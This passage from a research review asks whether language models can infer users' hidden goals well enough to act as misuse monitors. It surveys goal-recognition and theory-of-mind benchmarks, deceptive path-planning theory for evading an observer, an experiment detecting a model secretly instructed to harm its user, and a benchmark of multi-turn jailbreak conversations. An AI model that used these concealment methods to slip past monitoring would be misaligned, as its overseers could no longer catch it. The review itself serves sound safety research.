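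Long output doesn't guarantee a good answer. The fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, produced more tokens than GPT-OSS but reached only 24.5% accuracy with the whole plan visible. In the Campus domain, it was right every time with 70% of the plan visible and wrong every time with all of it visible, where guessing would have been right half the time. It often returned an empty answer, so its scores mostly measure a failure to answer in the required format.

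All the puzzles also used ordinary words, such as "truck" and "stack". Earlier research on planning found that models do much worse when experimenters replace such words with meaningless ones. Nobody has yet checked whether GPT-OSS would do as well on these puzzles after that change.

### Goals without a list of candidates

A chat has no list of candidate goals, and a newer test removes the list from the puzzles too. The motivating example in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) is a customer who asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent. The customer expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but the chatbot pays at once from the checking account and triggers overdraft fees. Sikes and Sreedharan call the customer's real goal hidden because it was not in the request, but the customer isn't concealing it, so it is an open goal.

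Their experiment uses the same setup in five planning domains, including Blocks World and Driverlog, which also appear in the earlier test. The user wants two to six facts to be true at the end, but tells the robot only some of these goals and is mistaken about the initial state. A language model receives the stated goals, the true initial state, the user's mistaken version of it, and the plan the user expects the robot to follow. It has to use these to name all of the user's goals and no others.

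Under the more successful of two prompts, Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the unstated goals, depending on the domain. It got the complete set exactly right in only 12% to 52% of the puzzles it finished. Gemma-4-26B, a Google model of similar size, found 30% to 49% of the unstated goals and got the complete set right in 4% to 31% of puzzles. Both models also listed goals that weren't there. In some domains, this happened in up to a quarter of their answers.

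In Blocks World, Qwen3.5-27B, given the whole plan but no list of candidate goals, named the exact goals in 19% of puzzles. GPT-OSS, given a whole plan and a list of 20 candidates, included the right goal in its answer in 99%. The models and the puzzles differ, so the lack of a list can't account for all of this gap. A perfect score may be impossible without a list, because the state at the end of a plan contains side effects as well as what the user wanted, and the plan doesn't mark which is which. Sikes and Sreedharan report no human score, which would show how much of the goal a careful observer could recover.

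None of the models asked the user questions unless the prompt told them to. When it did, their performance improved greatly in some domains. The questions were answered by another language model, which played the user and knew the true goals. A real user would help in this way only if they wanted the model to get the goal right.

### Everyday requests

Planning puzzles leave out most of what makes ordinary requests hard to interpret, such as vague wording and social convention. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) combines 49 existing datasets into one test of 12,909 items, covering banking queries, customer support, maths tutoring, scientific writing, hate speech and many other subjects. Each item gives a text and up to ten statements of intent, and the model must select every correct one. Answers are scored by F1, which is 100 for exactly the right selection and lower when the model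 selects wrong statements or misses correct ones.

None of the 20 models reached 60. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.7, Claude Opus 4.7 57.3 and GPT-5.4 50.7. Yin and colleagues estimate that people would score 81.1, based on how often the people who labelled the original datasets agreed with each other. Nobody took the test itself, and many of the datasets report no agreement figure. The estimate also mixes plain agreement rates with statistics that correct for chance, which are on a different scale from F1.

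In the paper, 17 of the 20 models did worse than random guessing on a harder set of 470 items. Yin and colleagues built this set from items that all 11 open models had failed on a first attempt, so those models were almost certain to score low. The selection did not use the proprietary models, three of which beat the guessing score of 15.2. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 24.7. Items that many models fail may be difficult, but their labels may also be ambiguous or wrong.

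Part of the gap on the full test probably reflects labelling conventions. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a very small model, on items from the same datasets, and its score rose from 38.1 to 70.5, well above every frontier model. They then repeated the training with one subject area left out at a time and tested the model on that area. Full training raised the score on daily-life requests by 37 points, but training on all the other areas raised it by only 5. For empathetic responses, the gains were 50 points and 1 point respectively. Some improvement did transfer, including 24 of the 33 points gained on general questions. But if the training had mainly taught the model to understand people, much more of the improvement should have transferred.

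A model can correctly infer what a customer wants and still pick a different label from the annotators when two labels are similar, so the test probably understates how well current models interpret ordinary requests. However, the open models averaged lower on dialogues (36) than on single queries (45), which is a reason for caution about conversations. The dialogues and single queries come from different datasets, so the length of the exchange may not be the cause.

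Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, test comprehension without labels. They reason that a model that understands a request should give the same answers however the user words it, and different answers when the user wants something different. For example, if a user asks how much water a group of hikers should carry, rewording the question should not change the model's estimate, but doubling the number of hikers should.

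To measure this, they asked five models for numerical estimates about travel, money, health, logistics and social plans. They varied the details of each question, produced ten wordings by translating it through several languages and back into English, and asked for 25 answers to each version. If $v$ is the answer, scaled so that its total variance is 1, $I$ the intent and $p$ the wording, the variance splits into three parts:

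$$1 = \underbrace{\text{Var}_I\big(E[v \mid I]\big)}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[\text{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])\big]}_{\text{wording}} + \underbrace{E_I\big[E_{p \mid I}[\text{Var}(v \mid p)]\big]}_{\text{remaining randomness}}$$

The answers of a model that understands its users should vary a lot with the user's intent and little with the wording. Intent explained about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models' answers also depended more on wording, mainly because so much of the small models' variation was random.

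The method tests whether a model responds to the substance of a question, which is easier than inferring the purpose behind it. A model could estimate the hikers' water perfectly without knowing why they are going. But it needs to answer consistently across different wordings before it can do anything harder. If rewording a question changes the answer when the intent stays the same, it may well change the inferred goal too.

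### Goals inferred from behaviour

People also reveal goals without putting them into words. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had 348 people wear camera glasses and act out short scripts. In one script, a person puts an object in a recycling bin while a different kind of object lies in front of them. The model should infer that they want to know whether the second object is recyclable. Because the scripts specify the goals, the researchers know the right answer for each of the 3,477 recordings.

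This test has a human baseline, from eleven people who watched a selection of the recordings and chose the wearer's goal from four options. They were right 97% of the time when the wrong options were unrelated to the true goal, and 93% when those options were similar to it. The best model scored 91% and 84%. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so a newer one may match people.

Performance fell sharply without options. GPT-4.1 chose the correct goal 88% of the time on the full set of recordings, but when it had to state the goal itself, its answers averaged only 0.55 on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (very relevant). Another language model scored these answers, and it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with each other. Nobody measured how well people would do without options, but a monitor for ordinary chats would also have to state the goal itself, so multiple-choice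 scores probably overstate how well it would do.

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that extend over many small actions. Its data include phone logs from 90 people who wrote down what they were trying to do whenever they switched apps. A model receives descriptions of the taps, swipes and typing. It has to divide the sequence into separate intentions and describe each one, such as ordering an iced coffee or booking a taxi.

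Yan and colleagues score each description by how similar its meaning is to the user's own description, where 1 is a perfect match. Without special training, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.32, with Gemini 1.5 Pro the highest. After fine-tuning, models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.47 to 0.50. They also divided the stream correctly 97% to 100% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o.

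The fine-tuned models divide a messy stream of activity almost perfectly, which suggests that the boundaries follow a simple rule. Participants recorded their intentions when they switched apps, and a fine-tuned model can learn to divide the stream at those switches. The fine-tuned models had also trained on earlier activity by the same people. As with everyday requests, some of the improvement probably comes from learning patterns specific to the dataset. The proprietary models in the comparison date from 2024 or earlier, and there is no human score for describing the intentions, so the test is better evidence of the value of training than of the limits of current models.

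### What improves with size, reasoning and training

Both Yin and colleagues and Veerabadran and colleagues tested several sizes of the same model family, which is the fairest way to isolate the effect of size. The brackets in the table give the number of parameters in billions. The camera scores are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday intent | Llama 3 | 27.1 (3) | 28.4 (8) | 43.9 (70) |
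| Everyday intent | Qwen3 | 38.1 (4) | 37.7 (8) | 44.2 (32) |
| Everyday intent | Gemma 4 | 40.5 (2) | 45.9 (4) | 49.4 (31) |
| Stating the goal from camera recordings | Qwen2.5-VL | 24.7 (3) | 40.0 (7) | 49.8 (72) |
| Stating the goal from camera recordings | InternVL2.5 | 21.3 (2) | 35.0 (8) | 48.7 (78) |

The largest model in every family performs best, and the gain is biggest when the model has to state the goal itself. Large models may do better partly because they are better at ignoring irrelevant information. In the camera test, each model also received calendar entries, messages and past recordings, most of which had nothing to do with the current goal. The irrelevant material interfered with the small and medium models, but the large ones mostly ignored it. Long conversations pose a similar problem, because only a few messages may relate to the user's purpose.

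Across model families, though, size doesn't reliably predict performance. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher on everyday intent than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Kunievsky and Evans likewise found that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did almost as well on their measure as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and they suspect that differences in training are part of the reason. Size also made little difference within the Qwen family in the phone test by Yan and colleagues, where the untrained models with 72 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 0.27 and 0.24. The larger model was worse at dividing the stream of actions.

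There is less evidence on whether reasoning helps. GPT-OSS's success on the planning puzzles is the best sign that it does, but that comparison involves different models. In *COINBench* (2026), which tests whether models can work out what consumers want by reading their online discussions of products, reasoning models did better on average than other models, but even the strongest models struggled to give a deep and broad account of the consumers' intent. When Yin and colleagues told two small Qwen models to think step by step, their scores rose by only 2 to 4 points.

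These results are compatible if reasoning helps most when the observer must track a changing situation. In Blocks World, each action changes which actions are possible next, and a model that skips a step will reach the wrong stack. By contrast, thinking longer about a banking query won't reveal which label an annotator preferred. If this is right, reasoning should be more useful for following a goal through a long conversation than for interpreting one message, but none of these experiments tests that directly.

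The results on open goals are encouraging for the capability view but incomplete. With the whole plan visible, GPT-5.4 recognised far more goals than GPT-4o, even though it did little reasoning first. None of these tests included a proprietary model released after May 2026, and the November test by Sikes and Sreedharan used only models with downloadable weights. A current frontier model that reasons before it answers would probably come close to the landmark program on the planning puzzles. Its performance without a list of candidate goals is harder to predict, and the best scores so far on that task are much lower.

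## What theory-of-mind tests show, and what they leave out

What a person tries to do depends on their beliefs as well as their desires. Someone who walks to an empty fridge may want milk and think there is some left. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have tested it in children since the 1980s, and researchers now give language models the same tests.

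### The false-belief test

The best-known test is the Sally-Anne task. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe a version with four steps:

1. Sally puts a sandwich on the table, where both she and Anne can see it.
2. Sally leaves the room.
3. Anne moves the sandwich under the couch.
4. The experimenter asks where the sandwich is, and where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

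The right answers are "under the couch" and "on the table". The first question checks that the child followed the story. To answer the second, the child has to set aside what they know about the sandwich and work from what Sally saw. A child who answers "under the couch" both times has understood the events but assumed that Sally also knows where the sandwich is.

A chatbot needs to make the same distinction between its own information, what the user says, and what the user believes and wants. Suppose the niece asks how to use her power of attorney to change her aunt's will. A power of attorney generally doesn't allow that. If the model assumes she knows this, it will conclude that she is knowingly planning something forbidden, when she may have misunderstood what the document does.

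Other people's beliefs matter as well. The thief's plan depends on the family not finding out, so whether the bank tells them is crucial. An observer that doesn't track who knows what will miss why that question matters more to the thief than to the niece.

### How the scores changed

The early results are now mostly of historical interest. The psychologist Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 75% of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to such tasks made GPT-3.5 fail. In one standard task, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Ullman made the bag transparent, and the model still answered that the person would think it held chocolate.

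Aoshima and Akiyama, of the Japanese telecoms company NTT, looked for a trend across successive versions of small open-weight models. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), they tested Llama, Phi and Mistral models released between July 2023 and October 2024, none with much more than 8 billion parameters. Each question had two possible answers. The score is the probability that the model gave to the right one, so guessing gets about 0.5. The results for the Llama chat models are typical of the gap between comprehension and theory of mind:

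| Model | Reading comprehension | Character with a false belief | Character whom somebody has deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The Mistral models improved somewhat on false beliefs, but no model in the study reached an average of 0.6 on them. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, raised comprehension but lowered the score for deceived characters in all five models that Aoshima and Akiyama could compare before and after.

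Scores this far below 0.5 mean that the models preferred the wrong answer. In one item, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her cart. The jar belongs to a recalled batch, but the label doesn't mention the recall, so she has no way of knowing about it. The right answer is that she will pay for the jar, and the wrong one is that she will tell the manager about the recall. Telling the manager is also the responsible thing to do, and post-training may have made the models favour responsible-sounding answers whatever the character knew. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning and outside their usual chat format. The results are good evidence that comprehension can improve without theory of mind, but poor evidence about what current models can do.

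Post-training can also help. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière and Jones (2026) followed two families of open models through their training. The models beat chance on false-belief tasks only if they were large enough and had trained on enough text, and post-training helped most on the items that best test for theory of mind. But a verb such as "thinks" still made the models more likely to attribute a false belief, even to a character who knew the truth.

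By 2026 the classic tests had become too easy. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on them. Apart from one slip by Grok, every model got full marks on the Sally-Anne tasks, including those about what one character thinks another believes. The models were also almost perfect on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings, with occasional mistakes on sarcasm and double bluffs.

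### Whether reasoning helps

Since the models might have trained on Ullman's altered tasks, de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. Claude earned 71% of the points with reasoning on and 50% with it off. This comparison is fairer than most because it uses the same model both times, but there were only 14 questions. Nearly all the remaining errors came from two alterations. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude identified this as a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But because the flower had been on top of the chest, Adu would presumably see where it had gone as soon as he walked in.

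De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but doesn't give them a new kind of theory of mind. A monitor would still benefit from that reliability.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, are more pessimistic. They compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on three larger benchmarks. The reasoning models did better in every comparison on one benchmark, worse in every comparison on another, and had mixed results on the third, HiToM. HiToM nests beliefs up to four deep (A thinks that B thinks that C thinks that D thinks), and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.84 on it at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.69 at its highest. Gong and colleagues infer that long deliberation harms social reasoning.

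DeepSeek R1 may have gotten many HiToM questions wrong because it ran out of room to answer. Its wrong answers were mostly 8,000 to 10,000 characters long, and Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is about that length in English. When they stopped Qwen3-8B after 1,500 tokens of reasoning and made it answer, its score rose from 0.48 to 0.71, which fits this explanation. Researchers would need to repeat the tests without the limit before concluding that thinking longer makes models worse at understanding people.

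The finding about multiple choice is harder to dismiss. R1 and Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM without the answer options, and their reasoning when given the options shows them comparing the options for the best fit instead of working out who had seen what.

### Humanlike answers or humanlike computation

Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over whether models have theory of mind comes from two different meanings of "having" it. Suppose a person infers someone's mental state from their actions, and a model is given the same actions. "Having" theory of mind can mean that the model's answer matches the person's, or that the model reaches its answer by the same process. Most claims that models have theory of mind rest on matching answers, while most denials rest on altered tasks meant to reveal a different process.

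Hu and colleagues prefer to test how a model reaches its answers. They compare a model that passes a benchmark to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever the program fails, its designer adds the missing answer, so its scores keep rising but it never learns to multiply. A company that trains its model on each newly published failure could likewise raise the model's scores without teaching it to infer what people think. A model can also pass a test by using a shortcut. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model can correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

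Altered tasks can be misleading too. People also do worse on them, although models did worse still. A model that fails the transparent-bag task might not have worked out that Sam can see through the bag, which is an error about the physical world. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that many of the errors on Ullman's tasks come from a weak grasp of how the world works rather than from a failure to represent beliefs. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) describes direct evidence that models represent beliefs. In the experiments it covers, probes could read characters' beliefs from a model's internal activity. Changing that activity changed the model's answers, so the model was using the information.

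Wording also has a subtler effect, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. Some versions of the bag task add that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, and Hu and colleagues point out that a reader may take this as a hint that she has to rely on the label. Someone watching the scene wouldn't get that hint.

Matching answers would be enough to detect misuse if the match held in every conversation that matters. The process behind the answers is important because it affects whether the match will hold in unfamiliar conversations. A user with a hidden goal can deliberately plant misleading hints like those in the bag story. Hu and colleagues want simple, clean tests for science, but they accept that the harshest tests may be appropriate for products that could cause harm, which would include a misuse monitor.

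### Making somebody believe something

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls the classic tests "spectatorial" because the test-taker predicts events they have no part in. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) make the model a participant in the story. One of the researchers works at Prolific, the company that recruited the human participants.

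In each task, the model has to achieve a set of goals by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, Olivia should end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room, when it is at reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception while she can't see it. Of the 600 tasks, 440 involved a false belief. Slater and colleagues also wrote a conventional version of every task, in which the model read the story and answered questions about who believed what.

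| False-belief tasks, per cent passed | Acting | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 77 |
| Human participants | 55 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 84 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 | 10 |

Only GPT-5 did better than the human participants. It would have ranked below Gemini on question scores alone, so a model's skill at answering questions about beliefs is weak evidence of how well it can plan around them. The human score is a modest benchmark, because it comes from 40 paid participants who had passed two practice tasks and had one attempt at each real one. But their success varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

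Everyone found true beliefs easier to produce than false ones. The paper's test statistic implies that the participants passed about 89% of the true-belief tasks and 55% of the false-belief tasks. Producing a false belief requires controlling what somebody doesn't see. Prolific's website describes the gap in Slater and colleagues' results as a "modest piece of reassurance", since deception is the harder skill. But GPT-5 had a much smaller gap than the other recent models, and if later models resemble it, that reassurance won't last long.

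A small gap could be encouraging for misuse detection, because a model that can work out what to hide from Olivia has some of what it needs to detect when a user is hiding something from it. But in these tasks the model is always the deceiver, and the characters go wherever it sends them.

### Games in which it pays to be unpredictable

Games provide an opponent with its own interests. In the inspection game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to shirk when nobody is checking, and the employer wants to inspect only when the employee is shirking. Either player does worse by being predictable, so each has reason to anticipate the other's choice and hide its own.

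Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and people play an employee who could work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, against a program that adapted to them. GPT-5 earned about as much as the people did and worked about as often, in 34% of rounds. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds, which the program could easily exploit, and earned about a third less. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 beat the human average, and its lead was largest against the most sophisticated program.

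Another result from Sohail and colleagues shows that higher earnings don't prove a player understands its opponent. They told three weaker models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, and all three earned much more. Yet only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted worse than chance, and its earnings still rose by more than half, probably because varying its choices made it harder to exploit.

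Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. The best models predicted people's choices in a social prediction game almost as accurately as humans did, but didn't improve as they saw more rounds. Unlike the models, human observers worked out a player's motives, such as greed or dislike of risk, and used them to predict what the same player would do in the inspection game.

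The two studies are compatible because they test different things. GPT-5 had to beat a program whose behaviour followed a fixed rule. The models in Shrestha and colleagues' study had to identify a lasting motive and recognise its effects in a new situation. The second task is closer to what a chatbot has to do when one user asks about dementia, then about bank alerts, then about forgotten signatures.

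The most informative of these experiments separates inferring an opponent's belief from using it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek, with two hiding places, against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read exactly. From the earlier rounds, the model had to estimate what its opponent expected it to do. Its estimates were worse than giving the same answer every time, with a mean squared error of 0.027 against 0.013. When the researchers supplied the correct belief, the share of decisions in which GPT-5.4 chose the best move rose from 67% to 96%.

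There were only 54 such decisions, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the size of the difference suggests that the hard part was inferring the belief from the history. A false-belief story leaves the reader little to infer because it states who was in the room and when.

### From stories to users with something to hide

A test question such as "Where will Sally look?" prompts the model to consider someone's beliefs. When a user asks a chatbot about a power of attorney, the model has only the user's own account and must consider the user's beliefs without being prompted. Most of these tests also concern beliefs, whereas detecting misuse depends mainly on intentions. Slater and colleagues say their results don't show how models would handle desires or intentions.

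The biggest difference is that the narrator of a test story is honest. Many characters lie to one another, but the narrator tells the model the truth about all of them. Even the hide-and-seek opponents only try to be hard to predict, and the record of their moves is accurate. High scores therefore make it less likely that a model will miss a hidden goal because it confuses its own knowledge with someone else's, but they are weak evidence that it can handle a false account.

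A test closer to detecting a user's hidden goal would have Anne tell the story. She has moved the sandwich and doesn't want anyone to know, so she mentions that Sally is forgetful, leaves out her trip to the couch, and asks where people usually find things they have misplaced. The model would have to infer what happened from an account designed to hide it, and also infer why Anne was asking.

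## Whether the skill carries over to goals that are deliberately hidden

Anne has to plan what to say so that a listener can't work out what she did. Researchers call this *deceptive planning*. The actor uses goal recognition to predict what an observer would infer from each possible step, then chooses steps that keep several goals plausible.

### Staying ambiguous on a map

Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), imagine a convoy taking an important passenger to one of five places, while an observer waits to send an assassin to the right one. Their observer uses a simplified version of Ramírez and Geffner's method. For each destination $g$, it compares the cheapest route from the convoy's current position $n$ with the cheapest route from the start $s$:

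$$\text{cost difference}(g) = c(n,g) - c(s,g)$$

The lower this number, the more progress the convoy has made towards $g$, and the more probable $g$ is. The route the convoy took to its current position does not affect this probability.

A step is *truthful* if it leaves the real destination more probable than every other one. Otherwise it is *deceptive*, even if the real destination is tied for most probable. The *last deceptive point* is the final deceptive step.

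Suppose a driver on a street grid has two possible destinations, both six blocks north of the start, one four blocks to the east and the other four blocks to the west. Driving straight north brings the driver closer to both at the same rate, so the observer gives each 50%. The corner six blocks north is the last deceptive point, because the driver has to turn there and the first block east or west reveals the destination.

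No other route could have kept the secret for longer. Masters and Sardina derive a distance from the real destination $g$ within which every step is truthful. With one decoy $g'$, it is

$$\beta = \frac{c(g,g') + c(s,g) - c(s,g')}{2}$$

On this map $\beta = (8 + 10 - 10)/2 = 4$ blocks, which is the distance from the corner to either destination. If there are several decoys, the decoy with the smallest $\beta$ sets the limit.

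*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) defines ambiguity for plans of any kind. A plan is *k-ambiguous* if it achieves the true goal and everything the observer has seen by the end is consistent with at least $k$ of the candidate goals. The opposite is a *j-legible* plan, which leaves at most $j$ goals possible. For example, a robot that can build chairs or tables, both of which need legs, can show its teammates what it is making by starting with the seat or the back. Users who volunteer context in a chat do much the same thing. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, also extends deception from routes to planning tasks in general.

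### What concealment costs, and when it has to end

On the grid, hiding the destination did not lengthen the route, because going north and then turning is as short as any other way. Real maps usually don't allow this. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a driver in Paris with three possible destinations. A route that makes progress towards all three is not the best route to any of them. After turning away from one, the driver can still keep it unclear for a while which of the other two is the destination.

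Masters and Sardina measured how much longer deceptive routes are, using 50 problems on video game maps with three decoys each. Direct routes had an average length of 215.9. The shortest routes that stayed deceptive for as long as possible averaged 248.7, or 15% longer. Going to a decoy first and then to the real destination was just as deceptive to their observer, but those routes averaged 375.2, or 74% longer. This strategy would also fool people less well, since anyone who sees the driver pass through the decoy without stopping knows it wasn't the destination.

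In the same experiment, 78% of the direct routes also counted as deceptive a tenth of the way to the limit, and 40% still did at the halfway point, even though these drivers were hiding nothing. Most routes are ambiguous near the start, so an observer who took ambiguity as a sign of deception would suspect most of the honest drivers early on.

An observer who sees everything will eventually learn where a deceptive driver was going, because the driver arrives and stays there. In one of Kulkarni and colleagues' examples, however, a sensor registers only that a robot has picked up a block and whether the block came from the table, not which block it was. Even after the plan is complete, several goals may fit what an observer with such limited information has seen.

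A conversation is more like the robot than the driver because it has no moment of arrival. The user collects some answers, leaves, and does the rest where the model can't see it. Something like $\beta$ exists only if the goal requires an answer that few people with other goals would need. If the thief must ask a question that nieces don't ask, that question corresponds to the last few blocks. But the conversation can stay ambiguous indefinitely if every answer the thief needs is also useful to a niece.

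The drawbacks of concealment are also different. Asking extra questions takes little effort, but obscure wording can make the replies much less useful, because a model that doesn't understand a request can't help with it. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers wrote the same compressed content in three English versions, each more explicit than the last. The share of replies in which a model recovered the task was 15.2 to 41.0 percentage points higher for the most explicit version than for the least explicit, depending on which of the six models was answering. The thief's questions about powers of attorney are clear and leave out only their purpose, which makes the replies much less likely to suffer.

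A chatbot has an advantage over the observer on the map because it can ask what the information is for. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out that earlier work on deceptive routes assumed a passive observer, and considers one who can interfere, as a chatbot can by asking questions. Such questions helped in Sikes and Sreedharan's puzzles, where the simulated user answered truthfully. A user with a hidden goal will answer with that goal in mind, but even a false answer commits them to a story that their later questions have to fit.

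### Observers that expect deception or learn from it

Masters and Sardina's observer doesn't expect anyone to deceive it. Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people who knew that they might be deceived. The true destination became clearer to these people as the route went on, but they still identified it less reliably than when the route was not meant to deceive, since knowing about possible deception doesn't supply the information that the route leaves out.

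An observer can also learn from repeated encounters with the same actor. In Cao, Xu and colleagues' *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), the observer is a neural network that first trains on honest routes and then encounters the same actor 400 times. Each time, it receives the first 40% to 60% of the route and estimates which of five destinations is the real one. It then updates on the full route and the correct destination.

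An actor that always deceived in the same way did well at first, because the observer had not seen its method before. It did worse as the observer learned to link the start of its route to its destination. An actor that only reacted to the observer's latest estimates also failed to keep up. The most successful actor trained to anticipate how the observer would change, and kept varying its routes. Its destination remained the hardest to infer throughout, and its routes were only slightly longer. In a harder version, pirates pursued the actor towards whichever destination the observer thought most likely. Every actor in this version was caught more often as the observer gained experience, but the anticipating actor was caught least.

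Both sides had better feedback than they would in a chat. The observer learned the true destination after every trip, but a chatbot company seldom finds out what a user did with the answers. The actor could see the observer's probabilities, while a chatbot user sees only the reply. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed disguise will stop working against an observer with reliable feedback, but how quickly it would fail without that feedback is an open question.

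### How weak evidence adds up

In terms of probability, an actor who hides a goal is trying to bring the likelihood ratio of each action close to one. In the earlier Bayesian example, one user in 10,000 had the harmful goal, and each question was three times as likely to come from such a user. Suppose that concealment reduces this ratio to 1.2. After six questions the odds are then $1.2^6 \approx 3$ to 9,999, so the probability of the harmful goal is 0.03%, compared with 6.8% before. It takes 51 questions to pass 50%, where nine were enough before:

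$$1.2^{50} \approx 9{,}100 < 9{,}999 < 1.2^{51} \approx 10{,}920$$

The observer may not need to reach 50% before withholding help. If helping the thief is 50 times as bad as refusing an innocent user, the threshold is about 2%. Reaching 2% still takes five questions at a ratio of three and 30 at a ratio of 1.2, and few conversations have 30 questions.

A false explanation can push the ratio below one. If the observer believes that harmful users give a certain explanation half as often as other users do, hearing it halves the odds that the user is harmful and cancels the evidence from almost four questions. If the observer expects both groups to give the explanation equally often, the ratio should be about one and the odds should barely change.

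With enough material, very weak evidence can still be decisive. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, demonstrates this for a model's hidden intentions rather than a user's. Amram secretly instructed a small chat model to want to harm its user but to act helpful and harmless, and removed any answer that looked suspicious. A *base model*, one that has not yet had the training that makes it a chatbot, then scored how probable each answer $x_i$ would be from a secretly harmful assistant ($A$) and from an ordinary one ($B$). Adding up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios gives the total evidence from $k$ answers:

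$$\Lambda^{(k)} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{P(x_i \mid A)}{P(x_i \mid B)}$$

With 30 answers, this sum ranked the secretly harmful assistant above the ordinary one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The text therefore contained evidence of which assistant had written it, but chat models missed it when Amram asked them directly. GPT-4.1 scored 48%, and the model that had written the answers scored 36%.

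The same method might work on users, but the observer's task was much easier in Amram's setting. The 30 answers were to separate questions, so they were closer to independent than the messages in one conversation. The observer also had an accurate description of both possibilities. Finally, a secret instruction may leave statistical traces in a model's output that a person's secret purpose doesn't leave in their messages.

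### A test of recovering hidden objectives

ObjexMT, the 2025 benchmark by Kim and colleagues, is the most direct test so far of whether models can name a goal that somebody has disguised. It contains 2,817 conversations in which a user tries to get harmful help over several turns. They come from three public collections:

- *MHJ* consists of jailbreaks that people wrote.
- *SafeMTData_1K* consists of conversations for safety training, some of which include refusals. Kim and colleagues classify it as partly automated.
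- *Attack600* starts from single harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set, which software expanded into conversations.

The original dataset gave a one-sentence statement of the objective in each case. A model read the whole transcript and wrote its own one-sentence version, along with a confidence score from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 then rated how similar the two sentences were, also from 0 to 1. An answer that added detail to the right objective could still count as an exact match.

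Two AI safety experts judged 300 answers to help set how similar an answer had to be to the reference to count as correct. A threshold of 0.66 matched their judgments best, so Kim and colleagues used it for everything else. At that threshold, 97% of the answers the experts considered right passed, but they considered only 82% of the passing answers right, so the scores are somewhat generous. If the same error rates held for the whole test, the best model's accuracy would be about 52% instead of 61%. They may not hold, because the 300 answers weren't a simple random sample.

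| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong at confidence of 0.90 or more (%) | Wrong at 0.95 or more (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 61.2 | 29.4 | 23.6 | 0.259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 0.206 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 59.9 | 32.4 | 22.9 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.2 | 41.4 | 31.1 | 0.362 |
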